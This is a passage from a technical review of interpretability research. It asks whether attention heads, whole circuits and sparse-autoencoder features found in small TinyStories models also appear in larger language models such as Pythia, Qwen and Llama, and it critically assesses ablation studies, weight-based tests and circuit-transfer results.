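Later work has filled part of the gap in the right-hand column. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using artificial sequences whose patterns the models had to pick up from the prompt. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero left the two smaller models no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, which suggests that a larger model may have additional ways to do the task. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. This is good causal evidence in models far larger than any story model, though only for artificial sequences.

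Some induction heads in large models do much more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attends from each word to the earlier translation of the word that comes next. Another handles lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the digit depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Both heads pass the test with random tokens, so heads that pass it can all copy but can have quite different main jobs.

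### What to expect in story models

Eldan and Li's attention maps can't show whether story models have induction heads, because their model had only one layer. Testing for these heads directly takes little compute in a story model with two or more layers. Researchers can run the model on a repeated passage of random tokens, score every head for induction, and compare the effect of ablating the highest-scoring heads with that of ablating randomly chosen ones.

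Some properties of children's stories should favour induction heads. A story repeats the same few names and objects, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which in-context learning depended on items appearing in clusters like this. The same paper finds that induction heads take longer to emerge when the context is longer, and TinyStories are only a few paragraphs long.

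Induction could also be less useful if the stories keep reusing the same names, because a model can memorise what tends to follow "Lily" without checking what followed it earlier in the story. The amount of training may matter too. The window that Olsson and colleagues observed corresponds to about five to ten passes over TinyStories, so a single pass might not be enough, though their timing may not hold for models with other training settings.

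### Successor heads

Some attention heads turn an item from an ordered list into the next item, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found these heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2, three families of models trained on natural text, at sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

Their test uses the weights and doesn't require a prompt. For a token with embedding $e$, they calculate the scores

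$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(e),$$

where $\text{MLP}_0$ is the MLP in the first layer, $W_{OV}$ is the matrix that turns an attended token into the head's output, and $W_U$ is the unembedding table. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. Gould and colleagues ran this test on eight lists, including the numbers up to 200, days, months and letters, and counted a head as a successor head if it passed for more than half of the tokens. A head with random output would pass for roughly one day in seven and one number in 200, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

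The calculation assumes that the head attends to the right token, and it skips every layer between the first MLP and the head. It therefore shows what the head would write, but not that the model depends on it. Gould and colleagues also report that successor heads help lower the loss on real examples of succession in the training data, such as numbered lists.

Researchers examined one head in Pythia-1.4B in detail. They hypothesized that the model represents a token like "February" as the sum of two vectors, one for "second in the list" and one for "month". They trained a method to separate these vectors and tested it on Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. Combining the position vector of "VI" with the list vector of "January" gave "June", and combining it with the list vector of "Monday" gave "Saturday". The method worked for every numeral from I to XII that had a counterpart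 in the list, except I, V and X, which are also letters of the alphabet. For example, "I" is the ninth letter, so it gave "September".

Gould and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find features for the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "172", and also on "February", "second" and "twelve". When they passed such a feature through the successor head, it raised the scores of numbers whose last digit was one higher. To check that this pattern wasn't an artifact of the autoencoder, they trained a linear classifier on the representations of numbers alone to predict the last digit. It was correct for 94 of 102 tokens from the other seven lists.

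This account of successor heads is incomplete. When the researchers built a representation from the position vector of one token and the list vector of another, the head didn't always produce the right successor. Successor heads also perform other, unrelated tasks. Even so, the researchers saw similar number features in other models, which suggests that the heads share an algorithm as well as a behaviour. This is some of the best evidence that a type of head recurs in natural-text models across a wide range of sizes.

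The smallest model with a successor head has about as many total parameters as a large story model, but it was trained on ordinary text, which is full of dates, page numbers and lettered lists. Children's stories contain far fewer of these, so a story model might not develop a successor head.

### Attention sinks, a prediction from a toy task

Many heads in GPT-2, Llama, Pythia and other models put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. The pattern is odd because the first token is usually uninformative. The vector that the head copies from it is also unusually small, so this attention seems to add almost nothing to the head's output.

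Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, reproduced this in an algorithmic toy model. Each training sequence is a start-of-text marker followed by single characters. Usually, the chance of each character depends on how often it follows the previous one in Shakespeare. But after "t", "e" or a space, the next character copies the one before that letter or space, so "r" then "e" is followed by another "r". The smallest network they trained has one layer, with a single attention head and an MLP.

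The attention head does the copying, and the MLP predicts the other characters. When Guo and colleagues set the head's output to zero, the network could no longer copy, but it predicted the other characters as well as before. Without the MLP, the network still copied much better than chance, but its predictions of the other characters became almost random. So the head is useful only after "t", "e" or a space. Everywhere else it does best to add nothing, but its attention weights must add up to one, so it puts them on the start marker.

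Let $\alpha$ be the score that the head gives to the start marker, and suppose that it gives each of $M$ other tokens a score of 0. The marker then receives

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

of the attention. With $M=50$, that is 2% for $\alpha=0$, 75% for $\alpha=5$ and 99.8% for $\alpha=10$. Guo and colleagues show mathematically that training drives this process from both sides. As long as the marker contributes little, moving attention to it reduces the interference from other tokens. And the more attention the marker gets, the more damage any contribution from it would do, so training shrinks that contribution further. Their theory implies that sinks shouldn't form if the weights don't have to add up to one. When they replaced the usual attention function with one that lacks this constraint, the toy model learned the task without a sink.

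They then compared the toy model with large models trained on natural text. In Llama-2-7B they found a head that is active on computer code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia articles. In OLMo-7B, whose developers released snapshots from training, the contribution of the first token shrank steadily during training, as in the toy model. The scores from other tokens to the first token also became nearly identical. The theory had predicted this effect, which nobody had reported before. The theory also predicted that these scores grow with the logarithm of training time, but the evidence from OLMo was inconclusive.

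This is the clearest case here of researchers understanding a mechanism in a tiny network and then looking for it in large ones. It probably transferred so well because it depends on how attention works and hardly at all on what the text is about. Size still made a difference, because the first token in large models also has extremely large activations, which the toy model reproduced only with three or more layers.

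Attention sinks also make attention maps harder to interpret. The token with the most attention can be the one that matters least, so any map, including Eldan and Li's, should be checked against the information the head moves from each token. The head in Llama would look inactive if tested only on encyclopedia articles, and similarly, a Pythia head that does nothing on simple stories may have a clear function on other text.

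### Is the head the right unit?

All of these comparisons treat the head as a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues tested that assumption in the four-layer, 67-million-parameter Pile model. They decomposed the model with VPD, their method of splitting weight matrices into simple parts. The heads in a layer share one large matrix for queries and another for keys, so a part of either matrix can belong to several heads.

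A head's attention score is a sum over pairs of such parts. From position $i$ to position $j$, head $h$ has the score

$$s^h_{ij}=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_c\cdot R_{i-j}\,u^h_{c'}\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_j),$$

where $c$ runs over the query parts and $c'$ over the key parts. The vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activations at the two positions, $v_c$ is the direction that part $c$ responds to, $u^h_c$ is the piece of its output that goes to head $h$, and $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that encodes the distance between the positions. Each pair can therefore affect every head in the layer, with a different strength in each.

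The second layer contains what most researchers would call a previous-token head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the token before, but other heads in the layer also attend to that token a good deal. Using VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues attributed this to one query part and one key part, which matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. When they ablated the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had it, while ablating any other query part made almost no difference. The heads seem to collect mostly different information from the previous token, which would explain why the model uses several, but the researchers consider the evidence for this weak.

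The same query part combines with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, directing attention to the last boundary. Some heads attend to nearby boundaries and others to more distant ones. Another combination links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", though it sometimes picks an unrelated "it" from a previous sentence. This detector is mostly in one head, with a weaker contribution from another, so mechanisms differ in how many heads they involve. The evidence for both detectors is the strength of the interactions in the formula, and only the previous-token result is supported by an ablation.

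These findings come from one model and one method, and VPD's parts fail the strongest adversarial tests. If the findings are roughly right, counting heads can produce false mismatches between models. Suppose a story model has one head that gives 80% of its attention to the previous token, while a larger model has four heads that give it 30% each (invented numbers). A researcher who sets the threshold at 50% would find a previous-token head only in the story model, although both models move the same kind of information. Heads that share a function can also compensate for each other, so removing the best previous-token head might stop induction in the story model but not in the larger one.

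Counting heads can also produce false matches. The previous-token head in the Pile model also helps find text boundaries, so a similar head in another model may share only one of its functions. It would be safer to compare what a whole layer does and to ablate together all the heads that contribute to a function, or the parts those heads share.

The table lists the range of models for each type of head and the evidence at each end of that range. None of these teams ablated the same type of head in both a story model and a large natural-text model, so no type yet has a proven counterpart in the strict sense.

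| Head type | Smallest model | Largest model | Training data | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-distance heads in a story model | One layer, width 1,024 | Same model | TinyStories | Attention maps on one passage |
| Heads that follow characters and objects | One layer, width 1,024 | Same model | TinyStories | Attention maps on one passage |
| Previous-token heads | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M | The Pile | Attention weights; ablation of a part shared by several heads in the 67M model |
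| Induction heads | Two layers, no MLPs | 13B | Ordinary text | Ablation in small models and at 0.5B to 3B; behaviour and timing up to 13B |
| Successor heads | 31M | 12B | Ordinary text | Scores calculated from weights; detailed study of one head in Pythia-1.4B |
| Heads with an attention sink | One layer, one head | Llama-3.1-8B | Toy task; ordinary text | Ablation in the toy model; attention patterns in Llama and training measurements in OLMo |
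| "It" or "there" plus verb detector | 67M | Same model | The Pile | Interaction strengths between parts |

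## Do whole circuits for a task recur across sizes?

Two models with the same types of attention head may still do a task differently, because the heads can be connected in different ways. To compare whole circuits, researchers have to search each model for a circuit that does the task, using the same prompts and the same test of success.

### Four tasks in Pythia

The main study of this kind is by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at snapshots taken across the 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks, each with a set of prompts and a set of altered prompts that call for a different answer:

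| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation | Altered prompt | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | Mary gives the drink | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | A woman's name replaces Paul | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | The first year ends in 01 | 200 |
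| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | "The key on the cabinet" | 200 |

Suppose a connection between two components carries the activation $e$ on the original prompt and $e'$ on the altered one. The search gives it a score of roughly

$$(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e M,$$

where $M$ measures performance on the task (for the first task, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John") and the gradient $\nabla_e M$ describes how $M$ responds to a tiny change in $e$. The score estimates how much performance would change if the connection carried the altered activation. Tigges and colleagues then kept only as many of the highest-scoring connections as the circuit needed to reach 80% of the full model's performance, while all other connections carried activations from the altered prompt.

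By the end of training, every model except the weakest, Pythia-70M, performed about equally well on each task. The models also learned the tasks at similar points in training, and the relevant types of attention head appeared at around the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy a name from earlier in the text, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

For the indirect-object task, the team also worked out how the circuit in Pythia-160M operates:

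1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. In larger Pythia models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, help with this.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) pass this information on, which steers the name-mover heads away from "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

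To check whether other models do the same, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected types of head. For example, they compared the effect of ablating the input that name-mover heads receive from S-inhibition heads with the effect of ablating all their input. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. These shares stayed fairly stable through training once the circuit had formed.

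The heads that performed the tasks were much less stable. One name-mover head in Pythia-160M began moving names after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head stopped producing successors at about the time another head started. Performance held up in both cases. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for indirect objects and agreement, and 0.9 for greater-than. These correlations come from a handful of models and are based on the number of components, not the fraction of the model they make up. Pythia-2.8B has over 1,000 attention heads and Pythia-70M has 48, so the larger model's circuits could contain more heads and still be a smaller fraction of the model.

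This is good evidence that one algorithm recurs across a range of sizes when the training text stays the same, but the test is fairly lenient. At the first step, a head counted as an induction or duplicate-token head if its score was above average, which is true of many heads by definition. At the other steps, up to half of the effect may come from heads that fit no category. The team checked the algorithm in this detail only for indirect objects, and it warns that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions.

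The study also doesn't cover the sizes of most story models, since even Pythia-70M has more parameters in total than they do. Pythia-70M never learned the indirect-object task, so the comparison of algorithms starts with Pythia-160M, whose layers have about three times as many parameters as those of TinyStories-33M. The algorithm also doesn't seem to be the same in every natural-text model. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads lower the score of the correct name, which makes performance worse, whereas in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong name, which improves it.

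### Choosing between "her" and "his"

The pronoun task allows a more detailed comparison, because Bushnaq and colleagues traced a similar choice in their 67-million-parameter Pile model. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 58.6%. They used VPD, their method of splitting weights into simple parts, to find the parts involved, and two pathways stood out:

- **Gender:** parts of the first layer's MLP respond to "princess", among other words associated with women. The last layer's attention carries this information to "lost", as part of its general habit of attending to the previous token, and raises the score of "her". Ablating the part that writes out this information changes the model's top prediction to "his".
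- **Verb:** parts of the MLPs in the first and third layers respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely to come next.

Six parts are enough to reproduce the prediction, but that doesn't make them the whole circuit:

| Parts kept | Probability of "her" with only these parts | Probability when the other parts take their most damaging strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89.5% | below 0.05% |
| 150 | about 100% | 44.3% |

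Both selections predict "her" more confidently than the full model, because they leave out parts that favour other words. The 150-part version holds up much better under attack. Bushnaq and colleagues say it still misses some of the computation, which they don't try to explain in full.

The researchers repeated the analysis with "The prince lost". This circuit has 160 parts, 95 of which also occur at the same position in the princess circuit. The parts that carry the prince's gender are less specific than those for the princess, and respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When they ran the princess prompt with only the six main parts from the prince circuit, the model predicted "his". The model therefore seems to predict "his" by default and switch to "her" only when there is evidence for it.

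Tigges and colleagues describe Pythia's pronoun circuit as dominated by MLPs, with little activity in the attention heads, while the gender pathway in the 67M model depends on attention. But Pythia must use attention too, because only attention can bring information about "Paul" to the end of the sentence. The two results can therefore differ only in how much attention contributes or how many heads take part.

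The two methods also measure different things. Tigges and colleagues compare the scores of "he" and "she", so anything that raises both equally cancels out. Their search also scores a connection by the difference between its activations on the two prompts, which is close to zero for a component that responds only to the verb. Their method would therefore barely detect the verb pathway even if Pythia had an identical one. For the same reason, it would probably miss many of the 95 parts that the prince and princess circuits share.

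The evidence doesn't establish that the 67M model's pronoun circuit has a counterpart in Pythia. To test this, researchers would have to run the same prompts through both models and remove the gender information before it reaches the last token. The prompts should also place the pronoun further from the person, because a rule based on the last two words could correctly predict "her" after "princess lost". Both models were trained on the Pile, so even a match would be evidence about size and wouldn't show whether a story model chooses pronouns this way.

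### Closing a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues also studied how the 67M model closes an angle bracket in a short mathematical expression with the letters u and v inside. After "v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 54.7%. The circuit for this prediction has 158 parts, and most seem specialised for closing brackets and similar marks.

Attention in the second and third layers brings information about the opening bracket to "v". The two layers work partly in sequence, since the information from the second layer helps the third search for an opening mark. Ablating the third layer's attention output at "v" lowers the probability of the angle bracket to 2% and raises that of a closing round bracket from 7.9% to 27.9%. The model still predicts a bracket but no longer favors the right kind. Two MLP parts also help it pick the right kind, and ablating both lowers the angle bracket's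 probability to 4.6%.

This circuit would be useful to look for in larger models because it combines several layers and its task has a clear right answer. Children's stories contain dialogue but few angle brackets, so the closest equivalent in a story model might be the mechanism that closes quotation marks.

### The same task in a story model and larger models

Researchers can also choose one task and train models of several sizes to do it. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) does this with SQL, a language for requesting information from databases. The model receives a request in English and a description of a table, and has to write the query. For example, the correct query for "Show me the salary from employees" is `SELECT salary FROM employees`.

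The dataset has five difficulty levels, which add sorting, calculations such as counts and averages, filters, and combinations of two tables. In the synonym versions, the request often uses different words from the table, such as "earnings" for a column called "salary". Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models on these queries: a two-layer TinyStories model with 16 heads per layer, Qwen2.5-0.5B with 24 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B with 16 layers. On the third level with synonyms, the TinyStories model wrote 85.6% of queries exactly right, and the other two wrote about 99% exactly right. An appendix reports only 63% for the TinyStories model on the third level and doesn't explain the difference.

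To find the circuits, the team changed one detail of a prompt at a time, such as the table's name, and scored the connections much as Tigges and colleagues did. They kept the attention heads attached to the connections that consistently ranked among the top ten, set the output of all other heads to zero, and measured how much accuracy remained. They also tried random selections of about the same size:

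| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Kept | Accuracy | Accuracy with a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story model | Level 1 | Level 1 | 14 of 32 heads | 85.4% | 54.6% |
| Story model | Level 3 | Level 1 | 19 of 32 heads | 97.6% | 82.8% |
| Story model | Level 3 | Level 2 | 16 of 32 heads | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| Story model | Level 3 | Level 3 | 18 of 32 heads | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Level 1 | Level 1 | 14 of 24 layers | 71.6% | 30.0% |

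The chosen heads do better than random ones every time, but in the story model they make up about half of all heads, and a random half also does fairly well. In Qwen and Llama, the search mostly picked connections involving MLPs. Keeping only the few attention heads it found preserved just 5–10% accuracy, so the team kept every layer that contained an important head. For Llama this meant 14 of 16 layers, which hardly counts as a circuit. The story model's result is a list of heads and the larger models' results are lists of layers, so they can't be compared component by component.

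A second method, based on sparse autoencoders, gave results in the same format for the story model and Qwen. Preserving 80.6% accuracy in the story model took nine heads and the MLP, all in the first layer. Preserving 88.1% in Qwen took at least half of the heads in each of its 24 layers. The circuits make up 43% of the story model and 70% of Qwen by one of the paper's counts, and 17% and 61% by another. The share is larger in Qwen by both counts, which suggests that the computation is more spread out in the larger model, or that the method is worse at narrowing it down there.

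The results also depend on the type of ablation. When Harrasse and colleagues replaced heads with their average output instead of zero, the story model kept 99% accuracy on the second level with only one head intact. But random selections of heads did about as well under this ablation, so that head probably isn't the circuit. More likely, the other heads contribute something that hardly varies from query to query, which is lost when their output is set to zero but mostly preserved when it is replaced with its average.

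One similarity is the order in which predictions form across the layers. The team estimated what a model would predict if it stopped after each layer, and found that SQL keywords such as `SELECT` became likely in earlier layers than table names did. Their main example is Qwen. This is at most a loose resemblance, because a two-layer model has few layers in which such an order could appear, and any model that writes SQL has to predict both keywords and names.

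The story model also uses a shortcut. On the simplest level without synonyms, it takes the table's name from the table description and the column names from the English request, which works because the two always match. Harrasse and colleagues report this only for the story model, but changing the same names in the larger models' prompts would quickly show whether they use it too.

With TinySQL, all three models get the same queries and have to give the same answers. If researchers instead studied pronouns in a story model and SQL in Qwen, any difference between the circuits could simply reflect the tasks. But the three models started with very different SQL abilities. Before fine-tuning, the story model got 2% of queries right in one of the paper's tests, and Qwen and Llama each got 24%. The larger models' training text evidently included SQL, while the story model had to build the skill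 from what it had learned from children's stories. A single pass of fine-tuning probably reuses much of what a network already contains, so differences in the original training text, tokenizer and architecture remain.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If circuits recur, then knowing a small model's circuit should help to find the one in a larger model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this directly. They scored each attention head and MLP in the small model by its importance for a task, which gives a list of numbers $s$. A matrix $W$ converts this into a list of scores for the larger model,

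$$\hat s = sW.$$

Llama-3 1B has 528 such components and the 3B model 700, so $W$ contains about 370,000 numbers.

To learn them, the method turns each predicted score $\hat s_j$ into a setting $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and gives component $j$ in the larger model the activation

$$m_j a_j+(1-m_j)a'_j,$$

where $a_j$ comes from the original prompt and $a'_j$ from an altered one. Training adjusts $W$ so that the larger model's predictions stay close to normal while the average of the settings stays low. It never needs to know the larger model's true circuit, but it does require running the larger model on many examples.

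Shao and colleagues tested the method on six tasks: indirect objects, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions and two sets of science questions. For the score, they kept different fractions of the larger model's components, in order of predicted importance, and averaged how much of the model's performance each fraction recovered. A random $W$ scores about 0.25. A circuit can score above 1, because a partial model sometimes does better than the full one. The results for Llama-3 1B to 3B, where the method worked best, were:

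| | Indirect objects | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance measured directly in the 3B model | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Predicted from the 1B model, $W$ learned on the other five tasks | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The circuits predicted from the small model average 0.44, and those measured directly in the 3B model average 0.38. The prediction's lead comes from three tasks where the direct method is weak. It does no better than chance on addition and subtraction, and barely better on indirect objects. On the other three tasks, the direct method averages 0.49 and the prediction 0.44, which is still respectable for a task that $W$ wasn't trained on. However, most tasks have a close relative among the other five, which $W$ is trained on. $W$ learns from subtraction before it predicts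 addition, and from one set of science questions before it predicts the other. Only indirect objects and multiple choice have no such relative.

The method might also succeed by learning which parts of the 3B model matter for every task. This is a serious possibility because Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole components are barely specific to their task. Shao and colleagues tested it by shuffling the small model's scores before applying $W$. The result for multiple choice fell from 0.48 to 0.27, so that prediction depends on which components matter in the small model. The result for indirect objects fell only from 0.31 to 0.28. Matching components by relative depth alone did no better than chance on any task, so a head's position isn't enough to find its equivalent.

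For other pairs of models, the paper gives the best prediction as a percentage of the direct result. This flatters the weak cases, because even a random $W$ gets credit for its 0.25. The last column below instead gives the share of the gap between random and direct that the prediction closes, on multiple choice:

| Models | Random | Best prediction | Direct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
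| Llama-3 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that prediction gets harder as the difference in size grows. In the Llama rows, however, the predictions are about equally good for the 3B and 8B models, but the direct method works far better on the 8B model. The direct method may just happen to fail on the 3B model, which would make the best-known result the least typical. The Qwen results are poor for every pair, even though the 0.5B and 1.5B models have almost the same number of components.

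This is moderate evidence that importance in one Llama model helps predict importance in another. It does little to show whether the two models use the same algorithm. The smallest model in the study has about 500 million parameters, so going from a story model to Pythia would be a much harder case.

### Does architecture matter more than size?

The weak results for Qwen may mean that a model's design affects its circuits more than its size does. Venkatesh (2026) argues this in *Architecture, Not Scale*, based on three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, each attention head computes its own keys and values (the values are the vectors that carry what the head copies). In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share keys and values, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so six heads depend on each set.

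Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, choosing the most damaging first, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance. The facts were simple completions such as the capital of France, limited to those that all three models in a family knew:

| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
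| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than the differences within them. But removing one set of values in Qwen affects every head that shares it, so an ablation does more damage there. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 such sets, while Pythia-1.4B has 384 separate heads. One set out of 56 is a larger share of a model's attention than two heads out of 384, so the indirect-object result doesn't show that Qwen's circuit is more concentrated. The induction result doesn't clearly show it either, for the same reason. Only the difference for facts is too large to explain this way.

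Venkatesh also reports that factual recall in Qwen2.5 changes abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating all the attention heads in the first layer lowers accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, but by 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. In the 0.5B model, the most important head is in the fifth layer instead. According to the text, breaking the 0.5B model's recall takes eight ablations, but the table lists one. The evidence therefore supports a sudden change in which layer matters most for recall, but not in how many ablations it takes to break it.

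Three sizes are too few to show whether the change between the first two is sudden or gradual. The change may also not be specific to facts. In both larger Qwen models, ablating the first layer also does the most damage to performance on indirect objects. All later layers depend on the first, so damage there could impair nearly everything the model does. Venkatesh's controls ablated other layers, so they don't rule this out. Testing the same ablation on an unrelated task would help settle the question.

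The results for the smallest Pythia model are also odd. According to Venkatesh, Pythia-160M has no working induction heads and predicts repeated random tokens far worse than chance. Yet one of its heads puts 67% of its attention on the right token, and Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in the same model's indirect-object circuit. A problem with the prompts or the measurement seems more likely than a real absence of induction heads.

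Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, so the experiment can't show that shared keys and values cause the difference. The prompts for facts differed too, with plain sentences for Pythia and a question-and-answer format for Qwen. To isolate the architecture's effect, someone would have to train matched models with and without sharing.

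The number of ablations needed to break a task also doesn't measure the size of its circuit, because a computation that passes through a hundred components can fail when one of them is missing. This may be why the two studies that include Qwen2.5-0.5B got such different results. According to the table, Venkatesh could break its factual recall with one ablation, while Harrasse and colleagues had to keep at least half of the heads in every layer for it to write SQL.

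The TinyStories models, like Pythia, have separate keys and values for every head, so ablating a head is the same intervention in both families. If researchers replaced Pythia with a newer model that shares keys and values across groups of heads, they would have to remove whole groups of heads in both models to compare ablations fairly.

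## Do the features recur?

Researchers can compare circuits only on tasks that both models can do, and story models can't do many of the tasks that people study in large models. They can compare features without a task, by running the same text through both models and checking whether each has a direction that responds to, say, female names. A shared feature is weaker evidence than a shared circuit, but researchers can compare thousands of features at once.

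### Six neurons

Eldan and Li claim that story models are much more interpretable than larger models, partly because their neurons have clearer roles. They ran 20 stories (about 8,000 tokens) through a model and looked at the tokens on which a given neuron was most active. In the 1M model, they show one neuron that responds to pronouns that are the subject of a sentence, one to the action, and one to adjectives. A fourth responds when a story introduces its main character, as at "Sue" in "a girl named Sue". They see no apparent role for either of the two neurons they show from GPT2-XL.

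The TinyStories paper calls this evidence preliminary, and six neurons can't support a general claim. The fourth story-model neuron was chosen because it had the highest activation in the whole model, so only the other three are arbitrary choices. Without it, all three story-model neurons are clear and neither of the two from GPT2-XL is. If the choice of model made no difference, the three clear neurons among these five would all fall in the story model one time in ten. The samples are also a tiny fraction of each model, since the 1M story model has about 2,000 neurons and GPT2-XL about 300,000.

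The test also favours the story model because it uses only children's stories. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, describe a neuron in a smaller GPT-2 model that is active on medical text. The tokens that activate it most in 20 children's stories would probably look random. The two GPT2-XL neurons may have equally clear roles on text that Eldan and Li didn't use.

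Small networks don't always have clear neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with only 512 neurons, trained on the Pile. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers). If neurons in story models really are clearer, the narrow training text is a more likely reason than the models' small size.

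Bricken and colleagues give a simple example of why training can favour mixed neurons. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are four equally common kinds of input, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the network predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it is on for two kinds, the network always has to guess between two. The losses are

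$$\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln 2\approx 0.69,$$

so the mixed neuron is better. A story model has few neurons, which should encourage mixing, but it also has fewer kinds of text to tell apart. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

### Matching by activity

Because neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, most comparisons use features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. Researchers can compare when these features are active in each model. They can't compare the vectors directly, because a feature in Pythia-70M is a direction with 512 coordinates and one in Pythia-160M has 768. Even in two models of the same width, the coordinates may not mean the same thing.

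They run one text through both models and record the activity $f_i(t)$ of each feature $i$ in model A and the activity $g_j(t)$ of each feature $j$ in model B at every token $t$. The correlation between two features is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (f_i(t)-\bar f_i)(g_j(t)-\bar g_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_i(t)-\bar f_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (g_j(t)-\bar g_j)^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages over the text. Each feature in A is then paired with the feature in B that has the highest correlation with it. Here is an invented example with three features per model:

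| Feature | Lily | fed | her | dog | and | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correlations are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.46 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| A2 | 0.93 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| A3 | 0.88 | −0.29 | 0.45 |

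A1 matches B2, and both seem to respond to female words. A2 (animals) and A3 (dogs) both match B1, and B3 has no match. Six tokens are far too few for a real comparison, because high correlations would often arise by chance.

Bricken and colleagues conclude from comparisons between one-layer models that features "have some existence beyond individual models". These comparisons provide little evidence about whether features recur in models of very different sizes.

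### Comparing the arrangement of features

Two models could have features for the same words but arrange them differently, with "Monday" close to "Tuesday" in one and close to "work" in the other. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore pairs features by activity and then compares the directions of the paired features in two ways.

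The simpler measure is representational similarity analysis (RSA). It computes the distance between every two features within each model,

$$D_{kl}=\lVert d_k-d_l\rVert,$$

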